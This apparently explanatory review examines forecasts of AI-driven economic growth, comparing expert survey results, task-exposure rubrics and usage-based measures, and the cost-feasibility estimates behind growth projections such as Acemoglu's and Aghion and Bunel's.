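The Forecasting Research Institute study, which collected numerical forecasts from people inside AI companies, is the best available test of whether most of them expect explosive growth. Ezra Karger, Otto Kuusela and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, as well as superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. Their final sample had 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They drew the industry group at random from research and engineering staff at the developers of leading models and at well-funded AI startups.

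The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour. The researchers also offered prizes for the best written reasoning, though not for accuracy. Participants first forecast the economy as they actually expected it to be. They then forecast it again under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
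- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that would take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people do.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous researchers compress years of work into months or days.

The scenarios describe what AI can do, and the researchers reminded participants that regulation or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could delay its use. The table gives each group's average probability for the rapid scenario, then its median forecasts of annual US growth. The 2030 and 2050 columns refer to average growth over 2025–2029 and 2045–2049.

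| Group | Chance of rapid scenario | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2030, if rapid | Growth, 2050 | Growth, 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy | 16% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 18% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

No group's median growth forecast comes near double digits, even assuming AI outperforms people at most things by 2030. Economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth alongside impressive AI was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity and personal computers did. Others expected an aging population, trade wars, or shortages of chips and power plants to hold growth back.

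Forecasts varied widely around the medians, especially among the AI experts. For 2050 under the rapid scenario, a quarter of the 47 who answered, about a dozen people, forecast growth of 10% a year or more. A reporter looking for an AI expert who expects double-digit growth could easily find one, and might not learn that the group's median was about half as high.

#### Do the public statements represent the staff?

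Jack Clark, in his newsletter Import AI, compares following economic data while working in AI to watching a film in which nobody on screen has noticed the shark. He admits that most of the data look ordinary, but writes that "everyone working within AI" senses that the technology's capabilities are incompatible with the economy staying normal. The survey suggests that "everyone" is much too strong. Its industry respondents also work in places that AI is changing quickly, so even if Moll and Imas are partly right, working in such a place is not enough to make someone forecast explosive growth.

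There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this survey. The researchers sent about 2,200 invitations to AI company staff, but only 30 people finished the survey, and 27 of them met the criteria. People willing to give up a working day for a few hundred dollars may not be typical of staff at the leading labs. The detailed results also combine industry staff with policy researchers. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the survey prominently displayed historical growth rates, which may have pulled answers toward those rates, and that their sample may have missed the people with the most extreme views.

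The forecasts are also hard to compare because the survey asked about growth in the late 2020s and the late 2040s, while Douglas was talking about the 2030s and Amodei gave no date. An engineer could forecast 2.5% growth up to 2029 and still agree with both of them. The 2050 forecasts are a better test. The AI experts' median for that period is 3.0%, and a quarter of them forecast 5.5% or more.

A second survey partly makes up for the small sample. In February 2026, the institute put a shorter version of the questions to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answers forecasting questions every month. The 126 AI experts who replied gave rapid progress a median probability of 23%, compared with 15% in the main study. Their growth forecast for 2030 was still 2.5%. Their forecast for 2050 under the rapid scenario was 6%, somewhat higher than in the main study but well below what Amodei and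 Douglas describe.

The well-known statements probably come from one end of a wide range of opinion. People who expect an economic explosion have more reason to write essays about it than people who expect 2.5%, and executives attract more coverage than their employees. The executives may still be right, but their figures aren't a reliable guide to what the industry as a whole expects.

#### Disagreement about AI or about economics?

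Cunningham concluded that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the total variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2030, which includes both disagreement between economists and each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounted for 16% of the variance, while disagreement about which scenario would occur accounted for only 0.3%. Most of the rest came from individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts.

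So two economists who agree about what AI will be able to do may still disagree about growth. The researchers note a weakness in the test: two people can both say "rapid" but imagine quite different machines, and some of their disagreement about AI would then be counted as disagreement about economics. But written answers suggested that most participants understood the scenarios in similar ways, and the gap between 16% and 0.3% is large.

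### How earlier forecasts turned out

Industry forecasts of earlier technologies offer another check, though mostly through individual cases. McKinsey's *The Internet of Things* (2015) estimated that connecting physical objects to networks could be worth $3.9 trillion to $11.1 trillion a year by 2025. In 2021, the firm put the value in 2020 at $1.6 trillion. That value would have had to grow by nearly 20% a year to reach even the bottom of the original range by 2025. The firm's new range for 2030 was $5.5 trillion to $12.6 trillion, with a top only slightly higher than the one it had given for 2025.

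It is hard to say exactly how wrong the 2015 range was because no statistical agency measures the "value" of connected objects, in which McKinsey included consumer benefits that never show up in anyone's revenue. Its estimate of trillions of dollars for generative AI will be hard to check for the same reason.

The metaverse forecasts of 2022 already look much too high. Citi estimated that the metaverse could be a market of $8 trillion to $13 trillion by 2030, and McKinsey said it could generate up to $5 trillion by then. Meta renamed itself after the idea, but in 2024 its virtual and augmented reality division had revenue of about $2 billion and an operating loss of nearly $18 billion.

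Forecasts about specific jobs have failed too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked part-time at Google, said that people should stop training radiologists. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* calls this a "typical blunder," and hospitals are still training and hiring radiologists. Hinton was largely right that software would get good at reading scans, but wrong about what that would mean for radiologists' jobs.

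Some technologists avoid the risk by not giving a number. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, proposed a quantitative theory of accelerating growth in a 2001 essay. But according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, he was reluctant to turn his ideas into GDP forecasts in his book *The Singularity Is Near*.

#### When the cautious forecasters were too low

Consultants have also made estimates that were far too low. In the early 1980s, AT&T asked McKinsey how many mobile phones would be in use worldwide by the end of the century, and McKinsey estimated about 900,000. *The Economist* reported in 1999 that this many new subscribers were joining every three days.

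Cautious forecasts of AI's abilities have done badly. In 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do a year later on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The forecasters expected about 13%, but the actual score was 50%.

Forecasters made a similar miss in a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Participants estimated the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters put the chance at 2.3% and AI experts at 8.6%, but AI reached that standard in July 2025.

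These cases are hand-picked, so they don't show how often either side is wrong. They do suggest that a forecaster can underestimate what a machine will be able to do and overestimate what it will be worth, perhaps even in the same forecast. If that pattern holds for AI, the failure of cautious capability forecasts is a reason to distrust estimates that assume AI won't improve, but not much reason to expect growth of 15%.

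### What can be said for the insiders

People at AI companies use systems that the public hasn't seen, and they often know months in advance what the next ones can do. This gives them an advantage in forecasting AI, as the Olympiad forecasts suggest. But growth also depends on how quickly hospitals, builders and governments change the way they work, and AI lab researchers have no special knowledge of that. If Karger and colleagues are right that forecasters disagree mainly about the economics, seeing an unreleased model would settle only a small part of the dispute. Bank analysts and consultants can't use this defense unless the labs give them early access.

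The charge of generalizing from software has a better answer. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) points out that the best models for programming learned from very general data and are often good at many other tasks. If programmers benefited first from a general tool, their experience may be an early sign of what will happen elsewhere. This is a fair point about where AI will be useful, but it doesn't show how long the rest of the economy will take to benefit. The same essay notes that making robots at scale could remain a bottleneck even if the models that control them improve quickly.

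A commercial interest doesn't make a claim false. Goldman Sachs published enough of its method for outsiders to find the weak steps, which is more than many disinterested commentators do. Some of what AI executives say is also awkward for their business. When they warn that their product may cause unemployment of 10% to 20%, they advertise its power but also invite regulation.

#### Academic habits

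Economists have their own reasons to prefer familiar numbers. Of the nine government, institutional and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison, eight put US growth for 2025–2029 between 1.9% and 2.1%. An economist who wrongly forecasts 12% will be criticized for much longer than one who wrongly forecasts 2% along with most other forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some economists in the survey doubted that a developed country could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. Precedent is a sensible starting point, but the same reasoning would also have counted against predicting the growth that came with the Industrial Revolution.

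Their models may build in the same caution. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* observes that the basic parts of Jones and Tonetti's model would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. The model is a reasonable way to measure how much past growth came from automation, but it is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks AI differs from past automation, since that is the point in dispute.

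In another of Jones's calculations, AI replaces all cognitive labor, or half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. Spread over twenty years, that is less than one percentage point a year. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes the calculation as purely illustrative. The result may seem too low to readers who reject Jones's assumption that the work AI can't do will hold back everything else.

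Optimists reply with evidence from history. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth, one participant, Tamay, argues that growth today is much faster than it was before the Industrial Revolution, and that farming societies probably grew much faster than hunter-gatherers. He adds that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10% a year. The earlier accelerations show that growth can speed up a great deal, though they took generations or longer. Catch-up growth is weaker evidence than it looks, because those countries could copy technology and methods that already existed elsewhere.

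Neither side has persuaded the other much. In the 2022 tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts also estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in one year before 2100. The median superforecaster began at 5% and the median AI expert at 25%, so most AI experts also thought it unlikely. Participants read each other's arguments and could win rewards for predicting what the other group would say. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5%, while the AI experts' median was still 25%.

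The institute then recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them spend 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarize the other side's case well enough to satisfy that side. Their forecasts did not converge either. Asterisk concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak, so people reasonably stay close to their initial beliefs, almost none of which came from evidence about AI.

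## Which work tasks AI can affect

Task-level forecasts start with researchers judging whether AI could speed up each task people do at work. These judgments give a measure of exposure, the share of tasks that AI could speed up or perform. A task counts as exposed even if nobody ever uses AI for it.

To calculate exposure, researchers label each of an occupation's O*NET tasks using a written rubric. They turn the labels into scores and average them across the occupation's tasks, preferably giving more weight to tasks that take more time. For a national figure, they average across occupations, weighting each by the total wages its workers earn.

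### The 2023 rubric

Most of this research relies on one set of labels. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, labelled the 19,265 tasks then in O*NET. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They asked whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could cut the time a person needs for a task by at least half at equal quality. Quality was equal if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that an LLM had helped. The rubric has three main labels:

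- **No exposure (E0):** an LLM saves little or no time, or makes the work worse.
- **Direct exposure (E1):** an LLM can halve the time by itself, through an interface like ChatGPT.
- **Exposure with added software (E2):** an LLM can't halve the time by itself, but software that someone could build on top of it would. Tasks that require AI to handle images also count here.

"GPTs are GPTs" calls its 50% threshold for time savings "somewhat arbitrary." The researchers chose it partly because annotators could apply it easily, and partly because they guessed that real savings would be smaller than the estimates. Under this threshold, a task on which AI saves a third of the time scores zero.

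They combined the labels into three measures. Alpha counts only tasks with direct exposure. Zeta also gives full credit to tasks that need added software. Beta, the default, gives those tasks half credit because someone would have to invest in building the software.

The human raters were the authors, along with annotators experienced in reviewing the output of OpenAI's models. They knew LLMs well but had little experience in most of the occupations. The authors also had an early version of GPT-4 label the tasks, after adjusting its instructions to bring its answers closer to a sample of human labels.

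| Measure | Tasks exposed, human labels | Tasks exposed, GPT-4 labels | Human and GPT-4 agreement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha: direct only | 15% | 14% | 80.8% | 0.22 |
| Beta: half credit for added software | 31% | 35% | 65.6% | 0.59 |
| Zeta: full credit for added software | 47% | 56% | 82.1% | 0.65 |

Much of the 80.8% agreement on direct exposure could be due to chance. The humans and GPT-4 each gave that label to about 15% of tasks, so labeling at random at that rate would produce about 75% agreement. The low correlation of 0.22 better measures their agreement. They agreed more on whether AI could ever halve the time for a task than on whether it could already do so without extra software.

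The study's most quoted results are that 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed. Both use beta, which counts a task that needs added software as half exposed. "Half" is therefore slightly misleading, because an occupation where every task needs added software would score 50%. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) treats the same kind of average as the share of an occupation's tasks that are exposed, which is strictly true only if no task scored one half.

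The 19% also depends heavily on the half credit. By the human labels, 3% of workers have more than half of their tasks directly exposed, but up to 49% do if tasks that need added software count in full. In the version published in 2024, also called *GPTs are GPTs*, the figures are 1.8% and just over 46% of jobs.

### One occupation, worked through

Suppose that a college English teacher has six tasks, with the following made-up hours and labels.

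| Task | Share of working time | Label | Score (beta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading class discussions | 30% | No exposure | 0 |
| Marking essays | 25% | With added software | 0.5 |
| Advising students in person | 15% | No exposure | 0 |
| Drafting tests and handouts | 10% | Direct | 1 |
| Writing letters and emails | 10% | Direct | 1 |
| Keeping grade and attendance records | 10% | With added software | 0.5 |

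The scores add up to 3, so the simple average over six tasks is 50%. Weighting by time lowers it to 37.5%, because the two tasks AI can't speed up take nearly half of the teacher's week. The time-weighted figure would be 20% if only direct exposure counted and 55% if added software counted in full.

A single label can change the score a lot. The score would rise from 37.5% to 50% if the rater thought an LLM could mark essays well by itself, and fall to 25% if the rater thought students would get worse feedback.

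O*NET doesn't record the hours each task takes, so researchers have to approximate them. Eloundou and colleagues gave the tasks O*NET calls "core" twice the weight of the rest. They mention that ignoring a task's importance produces odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) instead uses time shares estimated from O*NET's surveys of how often workers do each task.

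The last step is to average exposure across occupations. Suppose a country's workforce consists of one million of these teachers, paid $80,000 each, and two million cooks, paid $40,000 each, and that the cooks' exposure is 5%. Average exposure is about 16% if every worker counts equally and about 21% if workers are weighted by their wages, because teachers are a third of the workers but earn half the pay. Growth forecasters prefer to weight by wages because an hour saved on better-paid work is usually worth more. Weighting by wages tends to raise the national figure, since Eloundou and colleagues found that better-paid occupations are generally more exposed.

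### Whole jobs or separate tasks

Before LLMs, the best-known estimate of this kind was that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, two Oxford researchers, had experts rate the occupations they felt confident about, then used a statistical model to rate the rest. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn later took into account how tasks vary within an occupation. They put only 9% to 14% of jobs in OECD countries at high risk, according to Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*. (Gupta and Kumar call the 47% a share of occupations, but Frey and Osborne were counting jobs.)

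An estimate of how many jobs are at high risk depends heavily on whether the method rates occupations or tasks. If 50 of 100 bookkeepers enter figures all day and the other 50 spend most of their time sorting out problems with clients, a method that rates whole occupations has to put either all 100 at high risk or none. A method that rates tasks can put 50 at high risk and still count the data entry that the other 50 do.

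A similar difference probably explains part of the gap between Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's. *AI Economics* (2026) explains that both start from the same formula, whose first term is the share of tasks AI can do, weighted by wages. Acemoglu sets this share at about 20%, while Aghion and Bunel set it at 60%. The formula multiplies its terms, so this difference alone makes Aghion and Bunel's estimate three times as large as Acemoglu's. Their other choices account for the remaining factor of about three.

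Acemoglu's 20% comes from the work of Eloundou and colleagues, according to MIT. It is a share of tasks, but is easy to confuse with their finding that 19% of workers have at least half of their tasks exposed. Aghion and Bunel's 60% appears to come from research that counts jobs. It matches the IMF's 2024 estimate of the share of jobs in advanced economies that AI will affect. The IMF compared the abilities each job requires with those AI has and counted the whole job if they overlapped enough, so the English teacher's job would count as either entirely affected or not affected at all.

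But a forecaster could also get close to 60% from the 2023 task labels. Fully counting the tasks that AI can affect only with added software gives a share of 47% to 56%, and weighting by wages would probably raise it. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also uses the work of Eloundou and colleagues, and finds that AI could do 90% to 99% of the work in jobs that make up more than a quarter of US employment. By headcount, those jobs alone would contribute over 22 percentage points of exposure, more than Acemoglu's figure for the whole economy.

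The choice between 20% and 60% depends largely on how much weight to give tasks that need software that didn't exist in 2023. For a ten-year forecast, 20% looks low, because firms can build a lot of software in that time. Forecasters who use beta also risk counting the cost of that software twice. Beta counts these tasks at half weight because of the investment they need, and forecasters then multiply by the feasible share, which is supposed to allow for cost. It would be cleaner to count all exposed tasks in full and account for cost only in the feasible share.

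### Labels for newer AI

The 2023 labels describe AI that could write text and code but do little else without extra software. Current systems can browse the web, use ordinary office programs and work through long tasks by themselves. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) shows that policy research still relies on the old labels. It reports that the best models now score 26% higher than GPT-4 did on an index of AI capabilities, but nobody knows how many more tasks are exposed as a result.

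Newer models give different results when they apply the old rubric. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) tested three of them in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* and found that average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) reports that the averages ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 and that the models agreed on only 57% to 73% of the labels. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 rated them much lower. A growth forecast based on these scores could more than triple if its author changed only the model.

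The wording of the rubric may be partly responsible. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* uses a different rubric, based on how AI learns through trial and feedback, and three more recent models produced mostly similar scores with it. Their task scores correlated at 0.87 to 0.90, and their average scores for occupations ranged from 29 to 33 out of 100. This makes the measure more reliable, though all three models could still be making the same mistakes.

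#### Has exposure gone up?

Mouchel and colleagues relabelled all 18,796 tasks in a recent version of O*NET, using seven freely downloadable models. In their rubric, the AI system can browse the web and use standard office software with the same access as the worker. They gave the models news and research about AI and facts about each occupation's working conditions, and had them split every task into steps. Each task's label depended on whichever step took most of the time.

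Six of the seven models rated direct exposure higher than it was in the 2023 labels. But they put only 12% to 24% of tasks in the group that needs added software or vision, down from 41%. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) gives two reasons for a similar shift. Newer AI can do some of these tasks without the extra software, so they are now directly exposed. Others now count as unexposed because the models had to consider whether the work requires physical presence.

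The table shows how many US workers, in millions, are in occupations with exposure above 50%. For the last column, Mouchel and colleagues weighted the seven models so that their combined scores better matched how people use Claude, which gave most influence to the model with the lowest scores.

| Credit for tasks that need added software | 2023 labels | 2026 labels | 2026 labels, fitted to Claude use |
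|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Exposure therefore rose if only direct exposure counts and fell if added software counts in full. The fall comes from stricter instructions, not from AI getting worse. When the same seven models labelled the tasks without the background material or the splitting into steps, the number of workers at half credit rose from 39.0 million to 69.0 million. The only safe conclusion about the change since 2023 is that AI can now do more tasks without special software.

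In the version fitted to Claude use, the scores for some occupations changed a great deal. Court reporters had scored 0.96 and now scored 0.21, and the score for general pediatricians fell to 0.05, about a tenth of its earlier value. Paralegals went the other way, rising to 0.86 from 0.53. The overall ranking of occupations changed much less, with a correlation of 0.92 between the old and new rankings at half credit. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews a range of exposure measures and finds that they tend to agree that high-wage jobs are more exposed. That is useful for deciding which workers to watch, but a growth forecast depends on the level of exposure, which is much less certain.

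#### Looking at the steps

A rubric can miss practical obstacles that become obvious when someone describes how the work gets done. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a worker with access to a chatbot. The simulated worker split each task into steps, then estimated how many minutes each step would take and how many the chatbot would save.

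For one task, taking restaurant reservations, a rubric put the time saved at 80% to 100%, because AI can in principle handle the whole exchange. The simulation put it at 0% to 25%, because a chatbot with no connection to the booking system can't update the waiting list or call people when a table opens up.

In the simulation, AI could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half of the tasks in 46.6% of the 857 occupations, compared with 68.7% under the rubric. Apart from physical work and live interaction, the main obstacles were privacy rules and companies' internal systems. Nobody timed real workers, so the lower figure is still a model's estimate, though a more detailed one. It is probably too low for AI agents that companies have connected to their own systems.

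### Other countries

Exposure figures for the US don't apply to the whole world, because people in other countries do different work. Office and knowledge-intensive occupations make up 61% of employment in the US but 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) combines figures like these with exposure scores from the International Labour Organization. The ILO based its scores on Polish job descriptions and asked 1,640 workers to judge a sample of tasks.

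Their results for 141 countries range from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg, which has an unusually large financial sector. The share of white-collar workers explains 91% of the variation. Goldman Sachs made the same kind of adjustment when it extended its estimate from the US (a quarter of work) to the world (18%).

The true gap between rich and poor countries could be larger or smaller, because Murugan and colleagues assume that an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere. A shop assistant in Burundi may do very different work from one in Luxembourg. They also had no suitable data for China. Still, their exposure scores predict where people use AI. A country that scores 0.10 higher typically has about twelve times as much Claude use per working-age person.

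### Potential and observed exposure

The scores described so far measure which tasks AI could affect, but AI companies can also see what people use their products for. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic published a measure of "observed exposure" based on the company's Economic Index, which matches Claude conversations to O*NET tasks. A task counts if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as exposed and people use Claude for it at work often enough. It gets full weight if Claude does it alone and half weight if Claude helps a person do it.

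Even in computer and mathematical jobs, where AI is most popular, observed exposure is 33%, compared with potential exposure of 94%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, have zero observed exposure. Some tasks are absent from the usage data for reasons that have little to do with what AI can do. For example, authorizing drug refills is labeled as fully exposed in the 2023 ratings. Massenkoff and McCrory think that is correct, but they have not seen anyone use Claude for it.

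The usage data give the 2023 labels some support. Tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as exposed, directly or with added software, account for 97% of the Claude use that Anthropic matched to tasks. If people had used Claude equally for all tasks, the figure would have been about half. Wan and colleagues also found that most of the tasks people use Claude for are ones where their simulation predicts a worthwhile saving, but that people use Claude little or not at all for 79% of the tasks with a predicted saving.

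Observed exposure understates how much people use AI, because it covers only one company's products. A lawyer's use of a specialized legal tool doesn't appear in Anthropic's data, and counting assistance at half weight lowers the score further. Claude's users also differ from the workforce as a whole. Coding makes up 35% of conversations on its main website and app. Yin (2026) found that switching from one AI platform's data to another's changed the estimated effect on employment by a factor of 1.9. Reweighting the data to match the US workforce shrank such estimates by 42% to 93%.

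Some usage figures can make AI adoption seem wider than it is. Anthropic (2026) reported that people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49% of jobs. This figure counts every task that has appeared in the data so far, even if nearly everyone in the occupation still does it without AI. For a ten-year forecast, observed exposure is best treated as a lower limit on what AI can affect.

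### Do tasks add up?

The main objection to exposure scores is that averaging treats each task as a separate contribution to output. Murugan and colleagues point out that two occupations with the same average can be affected very differently if tasks depend on one another. The English teacher may draft tests twice as fast and still be unable to teach more students, because class discussions take as long as before.

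Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that if tasks are not a valid way to describe most work, their analysis "would largely be invalidated." Some evidence suggests that the method works worst where tasks are hardest to separate. Lund and colleagues note that results from the three models that Yin and colleagues tested differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix physical and mental work.

Gupta and Kumar argue that adding up separate tasks can also understate AI's effect. An AI agent that carries out a whole piece of work, such as researching a legal question and drafting the memo, takes over the coordination between tasks that people assumed would stay with the paralegal. This is plausible, but their forecast is weak support for it. They conclude that 93% of the 236 occupations they studied will be at moderate risk or higher in the San Francisco area by 2030, but this result depends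 on assumed adoption curves and keyword searches of task descriptions.

The usual defense of exposure scores is that they were never meant to be forecasts. Eloundou and colleagues say they measure what is technically possible and don't predict when people will adopt it, and Murugan and colleagues say much the same about their country scores. This is a good defense of the scores, but it doesn't cover a growth forecast that multiplies average exposure by an average saving. Such a forecast assumes that tasks add up, and anyone who makes one needs to justify that assumption.

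## How many of those tasks are worth giving to AI, and how soon

A firm has reason to use AI for a task only if the saving exceeds the cost. Forecasters allow for this by multiplying exposure by the feasible share, the fraction of exposed tasks for which using AI pays within the forecast period. Acemoglu set it at 23%, and the IMF and Penn Wharton forecasts use the same number, according to Cunningham's summaries. All three figures trace back to one study of computer vision (software that interprets images), not language models.

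### Where the 23% comes from

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) identified 420 tasks in O*NET that consist of looking at something and judging it, such as inspecting products for defects. For each task, they asked people familiar with the job how accurate a worker has to be. They then estimated what a vision system with that accuracy would cost over five years and compared this with the pay of the people doing the task now.

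Most of the cost comes before the system does any work. The researchers assumed that the engineering for any system would cost $1,765,000 up front and $242,840 a year in maintenance. Both figures come from a single project, which built forecasting software rather than a vision system. Collecting images and training the system cost extra, and these costs rise steeply with the accuracy required. Running the system costs only about 40 cents of computing for each hour of human work it replaces.

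The saving depends on how much the workers earn, how much of their time the task takes and how many of them the firm employs. Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a small bakery whose five bakers each earn $48,000 and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera and a trained model could spot spoiled food, but the bakery would save only about $14,000 a year.

The table shows how large the bakery would have to be for the system to pay for itself, with the engineering costs spread over five years at the study's 5% discount rate. The "bare-bones" version needs only a small engineering team and assumes that data and computing are free.

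| | Full system | Bare-bones system |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to build | $1,765,000 | $165,000 |
| Maintenance per year | $242,840 | $122,840 |
| Total, as an equal yearly cost | about $631,000 | about $159,000 |
| Saving per baker per year | $2,880 | $2,880 |
| Bakers needed to break even | about 220 | about 55 |

Svanberg and colleagues made this comparison for US non-farm businesses of every size. Vision tasks account for 1.6% of what these businesses pay their workers. Automation would be worthwhile for tasks that make up 23% of that share, or about 0.4% of all pay. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, which is larger than 99.9% of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

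Changing any one cost assumption, including cutting engineering costs by 80%, raised the share of vision work worth automating from 23% to 33% at most. Using the bare-bones costs raised it to 49%. The share would rise most, to 88%, if one system per task could serve the whole country.

#### A newer version of the test

Several of the same researchers have since modeled firms that automate only part of a task (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*). In their model, a firm can stop improving its system when more accuracy would cost more than it saves, and leave the hard cases to people. AI could profitably take over nearly all the vision work of airport security screeners, who mostly choose among a few possibilities, such as whether a bag looks suspicious. It would take over less than half the vision work of zoologists, who choose among about 250 possibilities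 when they classify animals.

The newer study's estimate depends heavily on how widely firms share the cost of building a system. The results above assume that firms share within their industry group, in which case AI would profitably take over 96.7% of vision work. Sharing across the whole economy would raise that to 99.6%. If every firm had to build its own system, the share would fall to 10.8%, and more than 99.99% of firms wouldn't automate any vision work. The 10.8% isn't strictly comparable with the earlier 23%, because it counts only the part of each task that AI takes over.

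### Does the figure apply to language models?

A chatbot is already a shared system, because one company trains the model and millions of customers use it for thousands of tasks. Suppose a subscription costs $30 a month and an office worker costs the firm $40 an hour. The subscription pays for itself if it saves nine hours a year, or about 11 minutes a week. A five-person bakery could easily justify a subscription for writing to suppliers, although it could never justify the vision system.

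Svanberg and colleagues recognized some of these differences, noting that language skills carry over between contexts better than vision skills do and that firms often have plenty of text to train on. They still expected many uses to need custom training, for instance on a company's own products, but left the number to later research. Li and colleagues didn't estimate that number either, since their estimates also cover only vision.

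Language models have also become much cheaper to run. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index found that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (roughly 750,000 words) between November 2022 and October 2024. The price of computing was rarely what made a task unprofitable, so this drop raises the feasible share less than its size suggests. It matters more for AI agents, which may work for hours on one job and use far more computing than a chatbot uses for a single answer.

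The larger costs are connecting AI to a company's systems, checking its work and dealing with its mistakes. Suppose a clerk takes ten minutes to write a letter, or four minutes to have AI draft it and check the result. That saves six minutes. But if one letter in twenty goes out with a mistake that takes two hours to sort out, fixing mistakes takes an average of six minutes per letter, which cancels the saving. The task isn't worth giving to AI in this example, even though AI can do it and the subscription costs almost nothing.

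*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) includes such risks in a cost test for AI agents. The test divides the cost of developing an agent by the number of times firms deploy it, then adds the cost of running it and a penalty for unreliable work, broken rules and damage to the firm's reputation. The penalty may make an otherwise cheaper agent more expensive than an employee. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't estimate how many tasks would pass the test.

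The 23% is therefore a poor guide to language models. It is probably much too low for tasks that a chatbot can do by itself, because almost any saving covers the chatbot's price. It could be about right for tasks that need software built for one company, which has similar engineering costs. So a forecast should use a high feasible share if it counts only directly exposed tasks, and a lower share if it also counts tasks that need added software.

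### Aghion and Bunel's 50%

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, object that the 23% covers only computer vision and that using it for a ten-year forecast implies AI won't get any cheaper. The second objection is clearly right, because Svanberg and colleagues described their result as holding "at today's costs" and separately simulated how it would rise if systems became 10%, 20% or 50% cheaper each year.

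Aghion and Bunel used that simulation to estimate that AI would be cost-effective for around 50% of exposed tasks within ten years. They read this figure from the chart by assuming that computing costs would keep falling at about 22% a year, the rate found in other research. Their upper limit of 80% comes from the line for costs that halve every year, a rate they linked to the growth in computing power used by language models. They kept 23% as their lower limit.

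The weakness is that the chart shows what happens when the cost of the whole system falls, while the 22% applies only to computing. Svanberg and colleagues had already included a 22% yearly fall in computing costs in their 23% figure. Engineering and data make up most of the remaining cost, and the researchers expected those costs to fall less predictably. They also warned that the slowest-falling costs would determine how fast the total falls, because the others soon become too small to matter.

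A better argument for 50% is the bare-bones case, which gave 49% without any fall in costs over time. The way businesses use language models is more like a small team connecting an existing model to a firm's software than a $1.8 million project. AI that writes code could also reduce the engineering cost. So 50% is a reasonable assumption for a ten-year forecast, though the price of computing is weak evidence for it. No one has yet repeated the full cost test for language models.

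### Profitable, adopted, used

Firms may not have adopted AI for tasks where it would be worthwhile, and those that have may use it for only a little of their work. Suppose AI contract review would be worth the cost at 80 of 100 equally sized law firms, but only 40 have bought it, and those 40 use it for half of their contracts. The feasible share is 80% and the adoption rate is 40%, but AI reviews only 20% of contracts. The time the profession saves depends on the last figure, so a forecaster who used the first would overestimate the savings by a factor of four.

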